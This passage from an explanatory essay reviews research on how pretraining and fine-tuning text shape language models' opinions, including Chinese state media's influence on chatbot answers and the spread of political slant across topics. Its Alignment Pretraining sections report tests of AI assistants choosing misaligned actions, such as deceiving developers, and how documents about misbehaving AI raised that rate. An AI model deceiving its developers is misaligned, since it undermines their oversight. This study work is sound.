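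*Alignment Pretraining*, a newer experiment, both removed and added writing about AI. It trained models from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text and another 50 billion of more selective text, then measured how often they gave misaligned answers, in which an AI acts against the intentions of the people it works for. Filtering out writing about AI made such answers less common. Adding invented documents about misaligned AI, at about 1% of the tokens, raised the rate on one set of questions from 45% to 51%. Adding a similar amount of text about well-behaved AI cut it from 45% to 9%.

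This is good evidence that a modest share of text, spread throughout pretraining, can change how a model responds when its values are at issue. It also shows a limit of the formula for skew. The downward shift was six times as large as the upward one. If the harmful documents pull the model towards 100% misaligned answers as strongly as the good ones pull it towards 0%, the formula predicts shifts of similar size from the 45% starting point, with the upward one slightly larger. Something about the documents other than their amount and direction must have mattered, perhaps how closely they resembled the test questions. An experiment with equal amounts of left-wing and right-wing text might also have lopsided results, and these wouldn't prove that models naturally lean to one side.

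### Models trained only on old text

The most extreme removal experiment excludes everything written after a certain year. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) introduces models trained on Polish text from before 1918 and lists several similar models. Ranke-4B is a set of four-billion-parameter models with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946, trained on 80 billion tokens. TypewriterLM has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of English from before 1913.

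*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks that TypewriterLM's training cutoff worked by measuring how improbable the model found descriptions of 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. Models with a historical cutoff assigned lower probabilities to descriptions of events after it, while Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model, showed little change across the centuries. The test measures knowledge of events, so it doesn't show whether a model from 1913 expresses the views of 1913 when asked about votes for women or colonial rule.

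A survey of such attitudes would be a strong test of how far pretraining text determines a model's views, because TypewriterLM's training also addresses the most obvious confounding factor. Turning a base model into an assistant usually requires modern example dialogues, which would bring modern opinions with them. The responses in TypewriterLM's training examples instead come directly from historical documents. However, the survey would show the effect of a whole era's published writing, so it couldn't isolate the influence of one newspaper or party.

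*Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found no evidence that asking state-of-the-art models to play someone from 1913 produces convincing period text. It concludes that the only sure way to avoid anachronism is to train a model solely on text from the period, as was done with the small GPT-1914, which was trained on books from 1880 to 1914. An instruction can change what a model writes, but traces of its modern training text remain.

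Smaller differences in the date of the training text also affect a model. Longpre and colleagues pretrained models on web text with cutoffs in 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, then fine-tuned them on tasks about news, tweets and science. A model did worse the further its pretraining text was from the year of the test, even after fine-tuning on examples from the right year. Scores fell by an average of 0.41 points for each year of distance in models with 1.5 billion parameters, but only 0.08 in models with 20 million. Studies of a corpus's influence that use very small models may therefore miss effects that larger ones would show.

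### Tracing an answer to its documents

Retraining a model for every document in a corpus is impossible, so researchers try to calculate what would happen if they did. The classic method is the influence function, which Koh and Liang used in 2017 to estimate how single training examples affect a model's predictions. Let *θ* be the weights that minimise the average loss over *n* documents, and let *f* be an output of the model, such as the probability that it praises the Velda Dam. If one document *z* counted for slightly less, the best weights would move slightly, and *f* would change with them. Extending that small change to the complete removal of *z* gives an estimate of how much the document adds to *f*:

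$$\text{influence}(z)\approx-\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f(\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta)$$

The term −∇*L* is the direction in which training on the document pushes the weights, and ∇*f* is the direction that would make praise of the dam more likely. When the two point the same way, the document gets a positive score. *H* describes how steeply the average loss rises when the weights move in each direction, so its inverse shrinks any push that would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the corpus. This is how the calculation accounts for the disagreement between sources that the averaging argument relies on.

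The formula gives a very close estimate in the earlier example, where 80 of 100 passages continue "The reform was" with "overdue" and 20 with "reckless". For an ideal learner, it estimates that each "overdue" passage adds 0.0020 to the probability of that word. Training again without one of those passages would lower the probability from 80/100 to 79/99, a fall of 0.00202.

Now suppose that all 80 passages come from one newspaper. Their individual influences add up to 0.16, but removing the newspaper would lower the probability from 0.8 to zero. The formula estimates the effect of changing one document while all the others stay in place, so adding up its results underestimates the effect of removing a source that supplies most of the text. In this simple model, a source with a share *w* of the text has a true effect of *w*, but its documents' influences add up to only *w*(1 − *w*). The error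 is negligible for a source that supplies 1% of the text on a topic, but the sum misses four-fifths of the effect of a state agency that supplies 80%.

Ranking the documents by influence doesn't solve the problem. The ten highest-scoring passages in the example would together account for 0.02 of a probability of 0.8, and nothing would distinguish them from the other 70. A fact such as a birth date may depend on a handful of pages, which could well appear in a top-ten list. But a favourable view of a government may depend on 50,000 articles that each contribute almost nothing, and the error of an approximate method can easily be larger than such small contributions.

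Searching the corpus for the words of an answer is simpler and takes much less computation. Ceron and colleagues mention a public tool that finds exact and approximate matches in the corpus of BLOOM, an open multilingual model. This works well for recitation, such as Llama's near-copy of the RT article. But a slanted default answer may not share any distinctive phrase with the articles that influenced it. If a chatbot writes that the dam "modernised the valley", the same words may appear in the state newspaper, an encyclopaedia and an engineering journal, and the match alone can't show which of them influenced the answer.

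*H* has one row and one column for every weight, so the original calculation requires far too much computation for a large language model. *Assert, don't describe* (2026), a study of which features of a text change how models reason about animal welfare, mentions a newer method called MAGIC that instead works backwards through the entire training process. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) adjusts the model by gradient ascent and, separately, by gradient descent, then looks for the training documents whose loss differs most between the two results. The method applies to an answer's style as well as its facts, and its rankings agreed closely with the effects measured in models retrained from scratch. This is encouraging because style, like opinion, is spread over many documents, but a writing style is easier to recognise than a political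 stance.

The evidence that comes closest to tracing a model's opinion to its training documents also concerns animal welfare. *Assert, don't describe* cites a 2026 study that reported that advocates' edits to Wikipedia causally influenced models' predictions. Concrete statements about what companies had committed to do had more influence in total than scorecards that rated the companies. Text that reads as plain reporting also had an effect in the bushfire experiment, where the story of arson arrests spread even when the posts gave the correct number. But influence on a model's predictions doesn't establish influence on its stance, since a model may get better at predicting sentences about corporate commitments without becoming more favourable to animal welfare.

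Different methods can also identify different documents as important, which is a particular danger when the question is political. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim, even if other methods found nothing. An accusation that a particular newspaper shaped a chatbot's views would be much more convincing if a model trained without the newspaper, and without copies of its articles, gave different answers.

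## State-coordinated news and a model's answers in Chinese and other languages

Several commercial chatbots describe China's government more favourably when asked in Chinese than when asked the same question in English. Earlier studies had reported similar differences, but the differences alone don't reveal their cause. Waight, Yang and colleagues investigated the cause in six studies, published together in *Nature* as *State media control influences large language models* (2026). In two, they looked for Chinese state text in training data; in one, they trained a model on such text and measured how its answers changed; and in three, they compared commercial models' answers across languages. They accept that each result has other possible explanations, but argue that state control of the media best fits all six.

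The researchers use "state-coordinated media" to mean news that a government scripts or selects. Their collection includes 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that an earlier study had traced to central government scripts. Both commercial and party newspapers printed these articles. Another 198,872 articles come from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political doctrine.

### State text in a filtered corpus

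DFRLab looked for the Pravda network only in the raw web archive. Waight and colleagues searched CulturaX, an open corpus built from Common Crawl that its creators had already cleaned and deduplicated. It has about 189 million Chinese documents. They compared these with the state-coordinated articles by counting the sequences of five words that two documents share. If no sequence occurs twice in either document, the similarity score is

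$$\text{similarity}=\frac{\text{sequences in both}}{\sqrt{\text{sequences in the first}\times\text{sequences in the second}}}$$

An article with 400 sequences and a web page with 900 must share 120 to score 0.2, the threshold for a match. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs. Even among pairs scoring between 0.2 and 0.3, each assistant judged that at least 85.6% involved copying, either of one text from the other or of both from a common source.

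The search matched 3.1 million documents, 1.64% of the total. The rate was about the same for pages that mention football or the weather, but for pages that name Chinese leaders or political institutions, it ranged from 3.3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. If matched pages had a stance of 1 and all other pages averaged 0, the formula for skew would give 0.016 across the whole corpus and 0.24 on the most heavily matched subject.

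A match shows only that a page contains some official wording. Most matched pages share a few passages with a state-coordinated article, and many combine several unrelated items. A foreign newspaper that quotes a script to criticise it could also match. The share of pages that praise the government may therefore be lower than 24%. But the two collections cover only part of what the Chinese state publishes. The team found higher match rates when they compared a sample of CulturaX with seven million articles from Xinhua, the state news agency, and transcripts of the nightly television news.

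Only 12% of the matched documents came from a known government or news site. The ten sites with the most matches included those of a biotechnology company and a machine manufacturer. The team's list of news sites is probably incomplete, but a developer who blocked every site on it would still keep most of this text. Waight and colleagues think some of the text came from newspapers that had to print the scripts, and more of it came from the spread of standard official language across the Chinese internet.

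They also point out that matched documents outnumber pages from the Chinese Wikipedia site by 41 to 1. That comparison is a little unfair, because it includes copies of state text on any site but Wikipedia's text only on Wikipedia. When they searched for copied Wikipedia text as well, the ratio fell to about 12 to 1.

### Official phrases in commercial models

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training text, so the team looked for traces of it in the output of the companies' models. They picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that best distinguish state-coordinated articles from other Chinese pages, and about as many that are typical of the other pages. They then gave each model the first ten words of a phrase. They counted the phrase as memorised if less than 40% of the continuation's characters needed to change to match the original.

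Three versions of GPT and two of Claude completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, at least as high a rate as for the ordinary phrases. A stricter threshold roughly halved the rate for state phrases. Official language is so formulaic that a model might guess an ending it had never trained on, so the team counted how many different endings each opening had in a sample of CulturaX. Only one ending appeared for 44% of the ordinary openings, compared with 6% of the state openings, so the state phrases should have been harder to guess.

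Many of the memorised phrases are strings of party slogans, such as the "Four Consciousnesses" and the "Two Upholds". These circulate far beyond the news, so a model could have learned them without training on a scripted article. The team therefore also tested three-sentence passages chosen at random from scripted articles that many newspapers had printed, and the models reproduced some of those too. This is better evidence that the articles were in the training text, but it isn't evidence that they skewed the models.

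### Training a model on scripted news

To see whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues further trained Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta with 13 billion parameters. They chose it partly because its original training text contained very little Chinese, and so probably almost no state-coordinated news. They trained three copies, each on a different set of Chinese documents:

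- scripted news, which the government had written
- other news from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted articles by broad topic, year and length
- general web pages from CulturaX that had little or no wording in common with state-coordinated articles, matched by length

The researchers saved a version of each model after every 6,400 examples, up to 64,000. Each example had at most 512 tokens, so the first 6,400 contained no more than 3.3 million. To save computing time, they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They then turned every saved version into an assistant by fine-tuning it on the same 6,706 instructions and answers, nearly all in English.

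The test consisted of 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. For each question, GPT-4o judged whether the further-trained model's answer was more favourable to China than the answer from a copy that had received only the fine-tuning. If the further training had no effect, the model would win about half of these comparisons. After training on 6,400 examples of scripted news, it won almost 80%.

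A win rate measures how often one answer is more favourable than another, but not by how much, so a model could win 80% of the time with answers that are only slightly more favourable. As a check, the team had GPT-4o rate each answer on its own as positive about China or not, and scripted news again produced the largest increase in positive answers.

The charts in *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*, a page on the project's website, show that all three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, including the general web pages. Without the two comparison sets, the team would have attributed the whole change to scripted news, although part of it came from training on Chinese text of any kind.

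Comparing the scripted articles with other state-controlled news is an even stricter test. Both sets are newspaper articles from the same years on broadly similar subjects, and they differ mainly in whether the government wrote the text. Because the state also controls the newspapers in the comparison set, the gap between the two probably understates the full effect of state control. However, the articles were matched loosely, using categories as broad as "local politics", so the scripted ones may have covered party meetings more often and road repairs less often.

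The models' answers to "Is China an autocracy?", translated from Chinese, show what the difference can look like after 64,000 examples.

| Further training | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | Yes. The central government holds concentrated power. |
| General Chinese web pages | Yes. It has a unitary system led by the Communist Party. |
| Other state-controlled news | No. It is a unitary socialist state with a "hybrid" political system. |
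| Scripted news | No. Its socialist system is a form of democracy, and China is a democratic country. |

The order was less clear for some questions. Asked whether Chinese local elections are fair, the model trained on general web pages answered that they are fair and just, and wrongly added that China has a multi-party system. The model trained on other state-controlled news also answered that they are fair, but mentioned some problems. The model trained on scripted news produced only praise.

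Training on scripted news in simplified Chinese also changed the model's answers in other languages. The effect was largest in traditional Chinese, then Japanese, then Korean, which is also how these languages rank by token overlap with simplified Chinese. English answers became more favourable too, but by less. This fits the earlier point that a model partly pools what it learns across languages. A government's text can therefore affect the answers given to people who don't read its language.

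### Objections to the experiment

One of *Nature*'s anonymous referees argued that the experiment was unlike the training of a commercial model. In a real corpus, the referee wrote, government text is a small part of the Chinese material, and neutral and opposing text surrounds it. The experiment trained a fairly small model on almost nothing but propaganda, so the referee was not surprised that the model came to agree with it.

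Waight and colleagues replied that state text is not such a small part of CulturaX on the subjects that matter most to the state, and that they had also trained models on other kinds of Chinese text. They added that the scripted news wasn't the last thing the model trained on, since the English fine-tuning came afterwards. But they agreed that nobody can run a fully realistic test without access to the companies' own training. In the paper, they describe the experiment as showing a plausible mechanism.

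The referee's objection is a good reason not to apply the 80% figure to commercial models. Llama 2's training data had so little Chinese text that almost nothing in that language contradicted the scripted articles, much as in the backdoor experiments. GPT-4o's training data presumably contains far more Chinese text that contradicts the government. The scripted news also came at the end of pretraining, which Waight and colleagues acknowledge probably increased its influence.

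These problems affect the size of the result more than its direction. The general web pages and the other state-controlled news came just as late in training, with just as little text to counter them, yet they had smaller effects. The content of the scripted articles therefore most likely explains the difference. Chance could also contribute, since the main experiment trained only one model on each set of documents. But the team reached the same conclusions with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, and with a different LoRA setting, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

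When the team translated the fine-tuning examples into Chinese and repeated the experiment, all three kinds of text changed the answers somewhat less. Commercial developers fine-tune in many languages, which is another reason to expect a smaller effect in their models.

### The same question in Chinese and English

If commercial models had learned from state-coordinated news in the same way, they should be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English. The team tested this by asking GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages. They translated each pair of answers into one language to hide which prompt had produced which answer. Nine research assistants fluent in Chinese then chose the answer that was more positive about its subject.

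On questions about China, they chose the Chinese-prompted answer 75.3% of the time. On questions about other countries, they chose it 52.8% of the time on average, which is close to chance. But the Chinese-prompted answer was clearly more favourable on some of these questions and clearly less favourable on others.

The team extended the test to more models, using a language model as judge. On questions about China, the judge found the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to China in 72.6% of comparisons for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o, 68.8% for Claude 3 Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude 3 Opus. These results show no sign that larger models are better protected. Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea when the question was in Chinese.

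Models used as judges can be biased, and here GPT-4o judged OpenAI's models while Claude 3 Opus judged Anthropic's. The team had people label a sample of the answers and used those labels to correct the judges' results, which changed the figures very little. Human and model judges also gave similar results for GPT-3.5, at 75.3% and 72.6%, although they used different sets of questions.

The questions in these tests, such as whether a leader is a dictator, are blunter than those most people ask. So the team repeated the audit with 822 Chinese prompts that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, taken from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All the commercial models they tested were again more favourable in Chinese.

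Most users never see such answers, because only about 1.7% of the Chinese conversations in WildChat were about Chinese politics. In roughly half of those, the user wanted the chatbot to write something, often a school essay or a work document. If that text is slanted, it can reach readers who never used the chatbot. WildChat's users agreed to share their conversations in return for free access, so they may not be typical.

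These results show that the language of the question matters, but Chinese and English text differ in more than propaganda. People in China may write more warmly about their country for reasons that have little to do with the government, and developers may put more work into making English answers balanced or critical. Waight and colleagues recognise the first problem and say their main task is to separate state influence from the general tone of Chinese writing. Their experiment with Llama helps, since scripted news had a larger effect than other Chinese text, but it can't show how much of the difference in GPT-4o comes from each cause.

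A model's developer can affect its answers more than the language of the question does. DeepSeek-R1, a model from a Chinese company, gave a more favourable answer about China than GPT-4o on 99% of questions, in both languages. As with Qwen, the cause could be the training text, the post-training or both.

The commercial models in the paper's main results are now old. The audits ran between late 2023 and early 2025, and the newest OpenAI model in them was GPT-4o. Waight and colleagues have since used models current in 2026 to repeat the memorisation test, the Chinese–English audit and a comparison of 37 countries, and present the results in interactive charts on the project's website. The site's written summary gives figures only for the original tests, so it doesn't show whether the difference between languages has grown or shrunk.

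### Press freedom in 37 countries

To test whether the pattern extends beyond China, the team chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of their national language's speakers. Poland qualifies, for example, but no Spanish-speaking country does. The team asked two GPT models and two Claude models about each country in its own language and in English, using nearly 5,000 questions in all, and compared the results with the country's score on the World Press Freedom Index, compiled by Reporters Without Borders.

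In countries with less press freedom, answers in the national language were more favourable than those in English. In the countries with the most press freedom, the answers differed little, or those in the national language were slightly less favourable. This counts against the idea that people everywhere write more kindly about their own country in their own language and models simply copy them. If that were the only cause, answers in Swedish and Danish should show the same tilt as those in Turkmen.

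The pattern held when the team used other measures of media freedom and when they compared against Spanish instead of English. It also held when they compared against Chinese, except for Claude 3 Sonnet. The pattern mostly disappeared when they asked about the United States and China in the same 37 languages, so it isn't just due to models being more positive about everything in some languages. But answers in the languages of less free countries were somewhat more favourable to China.

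Waight and colleagues note that this is a correlation. Only ten of the 37 countries fall into the two lowest categories of press freedom, and countries without a free press often differ from the others in other ways, such as wealth and how much their people write online. The team also searched only the Chinese training text for state media, not the text in these other languages, so the presence of state text from countries such as Turkmenistan or Vietnam in the corpus is an assumption.

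Questions about leaders showed the pattern least clearly. This fits the explanation less well, because state media usually guard a leader's reputation closely, so the pattern should be clearest there. Waight and colleagues attribute this result to the Claude models' reluctance to judge politicians. The choice of leaders may also have contributed. In most countries, half of the leaders in the questions were from the opposition, and a state-controlled press has little reason to praise them. Combining opposition and ruling-party leaders could hide a difference that would appear in questions about the ruling party alone.

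### Censorship and missing text

A government can also shape a corpus by removing text, and no search of the corpus will find what is missing. Suppose that 1,000 equally long pages discuss a provincial governor. The government scripted 200 pages with a stance of 1, and the rest are 400 neutral pages with a stance of 0 and 400 critical pages with a stance of −1. The average stance is −0.2, and it would be −0.5 without the scripted pages. If censors then delete 300 critical pages, the average rises from −0.2 to 0.14.

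In this example, deleting criticism moves the average slightly more than writing praise does, by 0.34 compared with 0.3. After the deletion, an auditor who counted state text would see its share rise only from 20% to 29%, although almost all criticism of the governor would be gone from the corpus. The auditor would find no pages that revealed the deletion.

In the experiment with Llama, the general web pages used for comparison came from an internet that the Chinese government censors, so they aren't a sample of Chinese writing free of state control. Censorship may have caused part of the increase in favourable answers after training on those pages. If so, comparing scripted news with them would underestimate the state's total influence.

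Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts, who co-wrote the paper, had already studied this problem in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021). They trained simple models of word meaning on Baidu Baike, an encyclopaedia subject to Chinese censorship, and on the Chinese Wikipedia, which China blocks. The Baidu Baike models associated different adjectives with concepts such as democracy and freedom than the Wikipedia models did. The encyclopaedias also have different writers and rules, so censorship may not explain the whole difference.

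Independent news can disappear from a corpus without censorship. Waight and colleagues note that state-owned outlets often publish for free because they don't depend on readers for money. Many independent newspapers charge for access, and some, including *The New York Times*, are suing to stop AI companies from using their articles. If the lawsuits succeed, state media will make up a larger share of the remaining news, even if governments publish nothing more.

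### When an institution has the most influence

Waight and colleagues propose that an institution will influence models most strongly when it publishes a large amount of a particular kind of text, phrases its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is scarce in training data and spoken mainly in one country. The Chinese state meets these three conditions fairly well. It supplies much of the writing about its own leaders, its newspapers print the same scripts, and about 71% of the world's Chinese speakers live in mainland China.

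Other experiments give each condition some support. The mixture formula implies that the amount of text matters as a share of the text on a topic, and consistent phrasing resembles the coherent falsehoods that Krestnikov's models learned as readily as the truth. But the three conditions together are still a hypothesis, because no experiment in the paper changes one while holding the other two fixed. The comparison between scripted and other state-controlled news comes close to doing so for consistent phrasing.

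The team tested the language condition on a subject that has little to do with propaganda, the ages at which children should receive vaccines. Health ministries publish official schedules, which differ between countries. Using data from 59 countries, the team asked three models in each country's main language how many months old a child should be for a given dose.

Whatever the language, the models most often gave the American age. They gave it for 65% to 78% of doses, partly because many countries follow the same schedule as the United States. Where the national recommendation differed from the American one, the team estimated that GPT-4o would be more likely to give the correct national age if the country had a larger share of its language's speakers. The estimate was 8% for a country with 60% of the speakers and 16.8% for a country with 98%.

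The national ministry's influence was twice as large where the language was confined to one country, but GPT-4o still gave the wrong age about five times out of six. Knowledge from elsewhere, probably much of it in English, outweighed the official text in the country's own language. Pooling knowledge across languages could also limit a government's influence on subjects that foreigners write about, but it would offer less protection on local politics, where there may be little foreign text.

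## Whether a slant spreads from one subject to others

Training on a state newspaper's articles about the Velda Dam could change only a model's answers about the dam (a local change) or also its answers on subjects the articles never mention (a general change). A general change would give one-sided text more influence than its share of any topic suggests. Researchers have produced general changes many times by fine-tuning finished models. The evidence from pretraining is thinner and mostly concerns subjects other than politics.

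### Why opinions travel together

A model might extend a slant from one subject to others because opinions cluster in human writing. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), a large study of how people judge AI answers on political issues, found that respondents who took the liberal side on one issue were more likely to take it on the others, though many respondents mixed liberal and conservative positions.

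Suppose that half of all writers lean left and half lean right. Among right-leaning writers, 80% want lower taxes and 80% want less immigration. Among left-leaning writers, 20% hold each view. Within each group, the two views are independent. An article arguing for lower taxes has an 80% chance of coming from a right-leaning writer. The chance that its author wants less immigration is therefore 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, compared with 50% for a writer chosen at random. A model that has learned this pattern predicts the rest of the article better. The persona account of truthfulness supposes that a model benefits similarly from distinguishing accurate authors from inaccurate ones.

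Adding a thousand right-leaning articles about taxes to a corpus wouldn't necessarily change a model's answers about immigration. An ideal learner's answers wouldn't change, because the mix of views in the text about immigration stays the same. But training can fit a real model to the new articles in two ways. It can change only what the model writes about taxes, or it can make the model more likely to write like a right-leaning author on any subject. The second may well be easier, since it reuses a pattern the model already has.

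In pretraining, the text about immigration counteracts this shortcut. If that text is evenly divided between two sides and the model shifts to giving them probabilities of 68% and 32%, its average loss on each such choice rises from 0.69 to 0.76, so further training on the text pushes the model back toward an even split. Fine-tuning a finished model on articles about taxes alone provides no such correction, so fine-tuning experiments are likely to overstate how far a slant would spread in pretraining.

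### Fine-tuning on a single political topic

The best-known early experiment tested fine-tuning rather than pretraining, and its models are so old that it is now mainly of historical interest. For *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) assembled about 6,000 instructions on six topics: crime and guns, the economy, gender, immigration, race and science. GPT-4 wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning response to each instruction. The team then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 on 1,000 responses about a single topic, after removing instructions that also touched on another.

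GPT-4 classified the models' answers as left (−1), neutral (0) or right (1). Both models moved in the intended direction on most topics, including topics missing from the training examples. After training on right-leaning responses about race, GPT-3.5 gave strongly right-leaning answers about science. A hundred left-leaning examples about gender were enough to bring Llama's scores on the economy and race close to −1. A hundred right-leaning examples about gender moved Llama clearly to the right on those two topics but hardly at all on immigration. The shift was still substantial when the team mixed 1,000 examples about gender with 52,000 ordinary instructions.

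These scores probably overstate what a user would notice. The prompt used to generate answers asked for a response that "reflects a distinct political ideology", whether right, left or neutral. If a model has to choose a position, its score can move from −1 to 1 even if it would give a balanced answer to an ordinary question. GPT-4 also wrote the training responses and judged the results, although the models shifted in the same directions on the Political Compass.

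Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, looked for the cause of this spread inside four newer models. They fine-tuned left- and right-leaning copies of the models on each topic and compared the activity of their neurons, the small units that make up a model's layers. About 4.35% of the neurons were general, meaning they differed strongly on all six topics, and another 0.65% were specific to particular topics. When they copied the activity of the general neurons from a right-leaning copy into the original model, its answers shifted to the right across topics. Copying the activity of the topic-specific neurons mostly affected one topic.

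In Llama 3.1 8B, freezing the general neurons during fine-tuning reduced the average shift on other topics from 0.63 to 0.42, whereas freezing randomly chosen neurons didn't reduce it at all. Zhang and colleagues describe the improvement as about 20%, which appears to be the absolute drop in the score. The relative drop is a third, so most of the slant's spread to other topics came through other parts of the model.

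Models also seem to have a shared partisan pattern before anyone fine-tunes them on partisan text. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) found a single direction in the internal state of Meta's standard Llama 3.1 8B assistant that separates Republican and Democratic text from Congress. Strengthening or removing that direction while the model was writing could reverse its stance. *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (2026) found that persuasion, without training the model, could amplify one of its beliefs and also move a related belief, but had little effect on an unimportant one.

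### Economics, sports teams and user feedback

More recent fine-tuning experiments have used less text and milder text. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained copies of GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with right-leaning, left-leaning or balanced answers in dry academic prose. They had a model judge rate the copies' answers on other subjects, such as criminal justice and the environment. These answers shifted by an average of 0.19 to the right after training on right-leaning answers and 0.17 to the left after training on left-leaning ones. Answers about food and holiday planning shifted too, but answers to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed.

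Text that wasn't about politics also shifted the model politically. Fifty answers to workplace questions, written like a consultant's advice, moved it 0.15 to the left. The answers tended to explain individual complaints by structural causes.

The effect was much smaller under other conditions. The shifts in Google's Gemma 3 12B were only 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left. When Graham and colleagues mixed the economics answers with an equal amount of ordinary assistant data, GPT-4.1's leftward shift fell by about half, and its rightward shift remained significant on only two of ten subjects.

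Graham and colleagues also report alarming answers, including claims about race and IQ, but these are weaker evidence that an ideology spread. They scored how extreme the models' answers were on prompts meant to draw out hard-right and hard-left views. The original model scored 0.09 on the hard-right prompts and 0.11 on the hard-left ones. The right-leaning economics model scored 0.28 and 0.31, so it had become more extreme in both directions. A model trained on false food-safety advice, which has no obvious political side, scored at least 0.60 on both, so some of the economics model's change was a general loss of restraint.

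*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) lists several possible explanations for this kind of spillover. The model might learn a simple feature of the training text, such as its tone, or it might infer a persona and apply it everywhere. Graham and colleagues' results give some support to both. Rewriting the same economics answers in a chatbot's usual style weakened the spread, so tone matters. The right-leaning models also became more likely to choose a right turn at a fork in the road, which suggests that some of the spread comes from the label "right" rather than from conservative beliefs.

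A cultural association isn't always enough to produce a partisan shift. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5 32B to name teams from the American South as its favourites and another to name teams from coastal states, using about 100 examples for each. Terry expected the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal. Both copies' political answers changed considerably, but in similar ways, and both copies expressed more support for gun rights and for abortion. They may simply have learned to state opinions, or become less coherent. If Terry had trained only the Southern copy and asked only about guns, the result would have looked like a conservative shift.

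A model that learns the format of a test can also appear to have changed its opinions. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026), fine-tuning a model on survey answers about one topic brought its answers closer to human opinion on nearly all the other topics. The topics overlap, which could explain some of this, but the model may also have learned how people tend to fill in surveys. Its free-form answers showed no noticeable change.

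A slant may also spread when models are trained on user feedback. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, trained pairs of identical models on simulated feedback, one from a 90% Democratic audience and the other from a 90% Republican audience. They removed a whole area of policy from the training questions and then tested the models only on that area. The two copies of Qwen2.5 1.5B still disagreed on 34% to 40% of questions, depending on the format. Some of that disagreement is chance, but the Democratic-trained copy gave more Democratic answers on average in every run. The slant spread less consistently in two other models. Mistral 7B showed a stable partisan difference mainly on economic policy and welfare, and in OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B the direction varied with the subject and the prompt.

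*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) uses training data closer to scraped text. It compares copies of Qwen3 8B further trained on political articles from Wikipedia or from Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written rival. In debates with simulated users, the Wikipedia copy adopted left-wing users' views more readily than right-wing users' views, as the original model did. The Grokipedia copy adopted right-wing users' views more readily. Both sets of articles covered politics broadly, so the experiment can't separate a general change in how the model responded to users from many changes on individual subjects.

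### Writing about AI in pretraining

The *Alignment Pretraining* experiment described earlier is the closest controlled test of whether descriptive text in pretraining changes a model's disposition, though it is about AI, not politics. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested 6.9-billion-parameter models on 4,174 scenarios in which an AI assistant could behave well or badly, for example by deceiving its developers. For 2,671 of these scenarios, they had other models write documents about AIs in similar situations, averaging about 2,800 documents of each kind per scenario. The other 1,503 scenarios had no such documents.

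| Writing about AI in pretraining | Bad choices, scenarios with matching documents (%) | Bad choices, scenarios without them (%) |
|---|---|---|
| As found on the web | 45 | 40 |
| Mostly filtered out | 31 | 22 |
| About 1% of tokens added, AIs behaving badly | 51 | 40 |
| About 1% of tokens added, AIs behaving well | 9 | 6 |

The documents about good behaviour changed the model's choices in both sets of scenarios. A similar amount of text about bad behaviour had a small effect in the scenarios it matched and none in the others. Tice and colleagues trained only one model for each condition, so chance may explain some of the differences.

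Part of the effect survived post-training. When the prompt also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose badly 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one pretrained on examples of good behaviour. The model pretrained on examples of bad behaviour chose badly less often than the ordinary one after post-training. Adding documents only in the last tenth of base training produced most of the benefit with about a tenth as many documents. However, documents about bad behaviour left a lasting increase in bad choices when they were added late.

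These documents describe what AI assistants do, and the test prompts identify the model as an AI assistant, so the model can apply the descriptions directly to its own role. Political commentary, such as an article praising the Velda Dam, does not describe that role. A closer political equivalent would be thousands of articles reporting that AI assistants support the government. The scenarios without matching documents were also about AI, so the experiment measured spread within one subject, not from one subject to another.

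### Toxic text that made toxicity easier to remove

Unwanted text in pretraining can also make an unwanted behaviour easier to control. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, start from the fact that a model represents many concepts as directions in its internal state. It has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. If *v<sub>i</sub>* is the direction for concept *i*, with length 1, its entanglement is its largest overlap with any other concept:

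$$E_i=\max_{j\neq i}\,|v_i\cdot v_j|$$

Suppose the direction for toxic language has an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for informal language. Pushing the model's internal state 10 units away from toxicity then also moves it 8 units away from informality, which damages harmless text. With an overlap of 0.3, it moves only 3 units away from informality. In a toy model with four dimensions, Li and colleagues found that a rare concept became less entangled with other concepts as it appeared more often in the training data.

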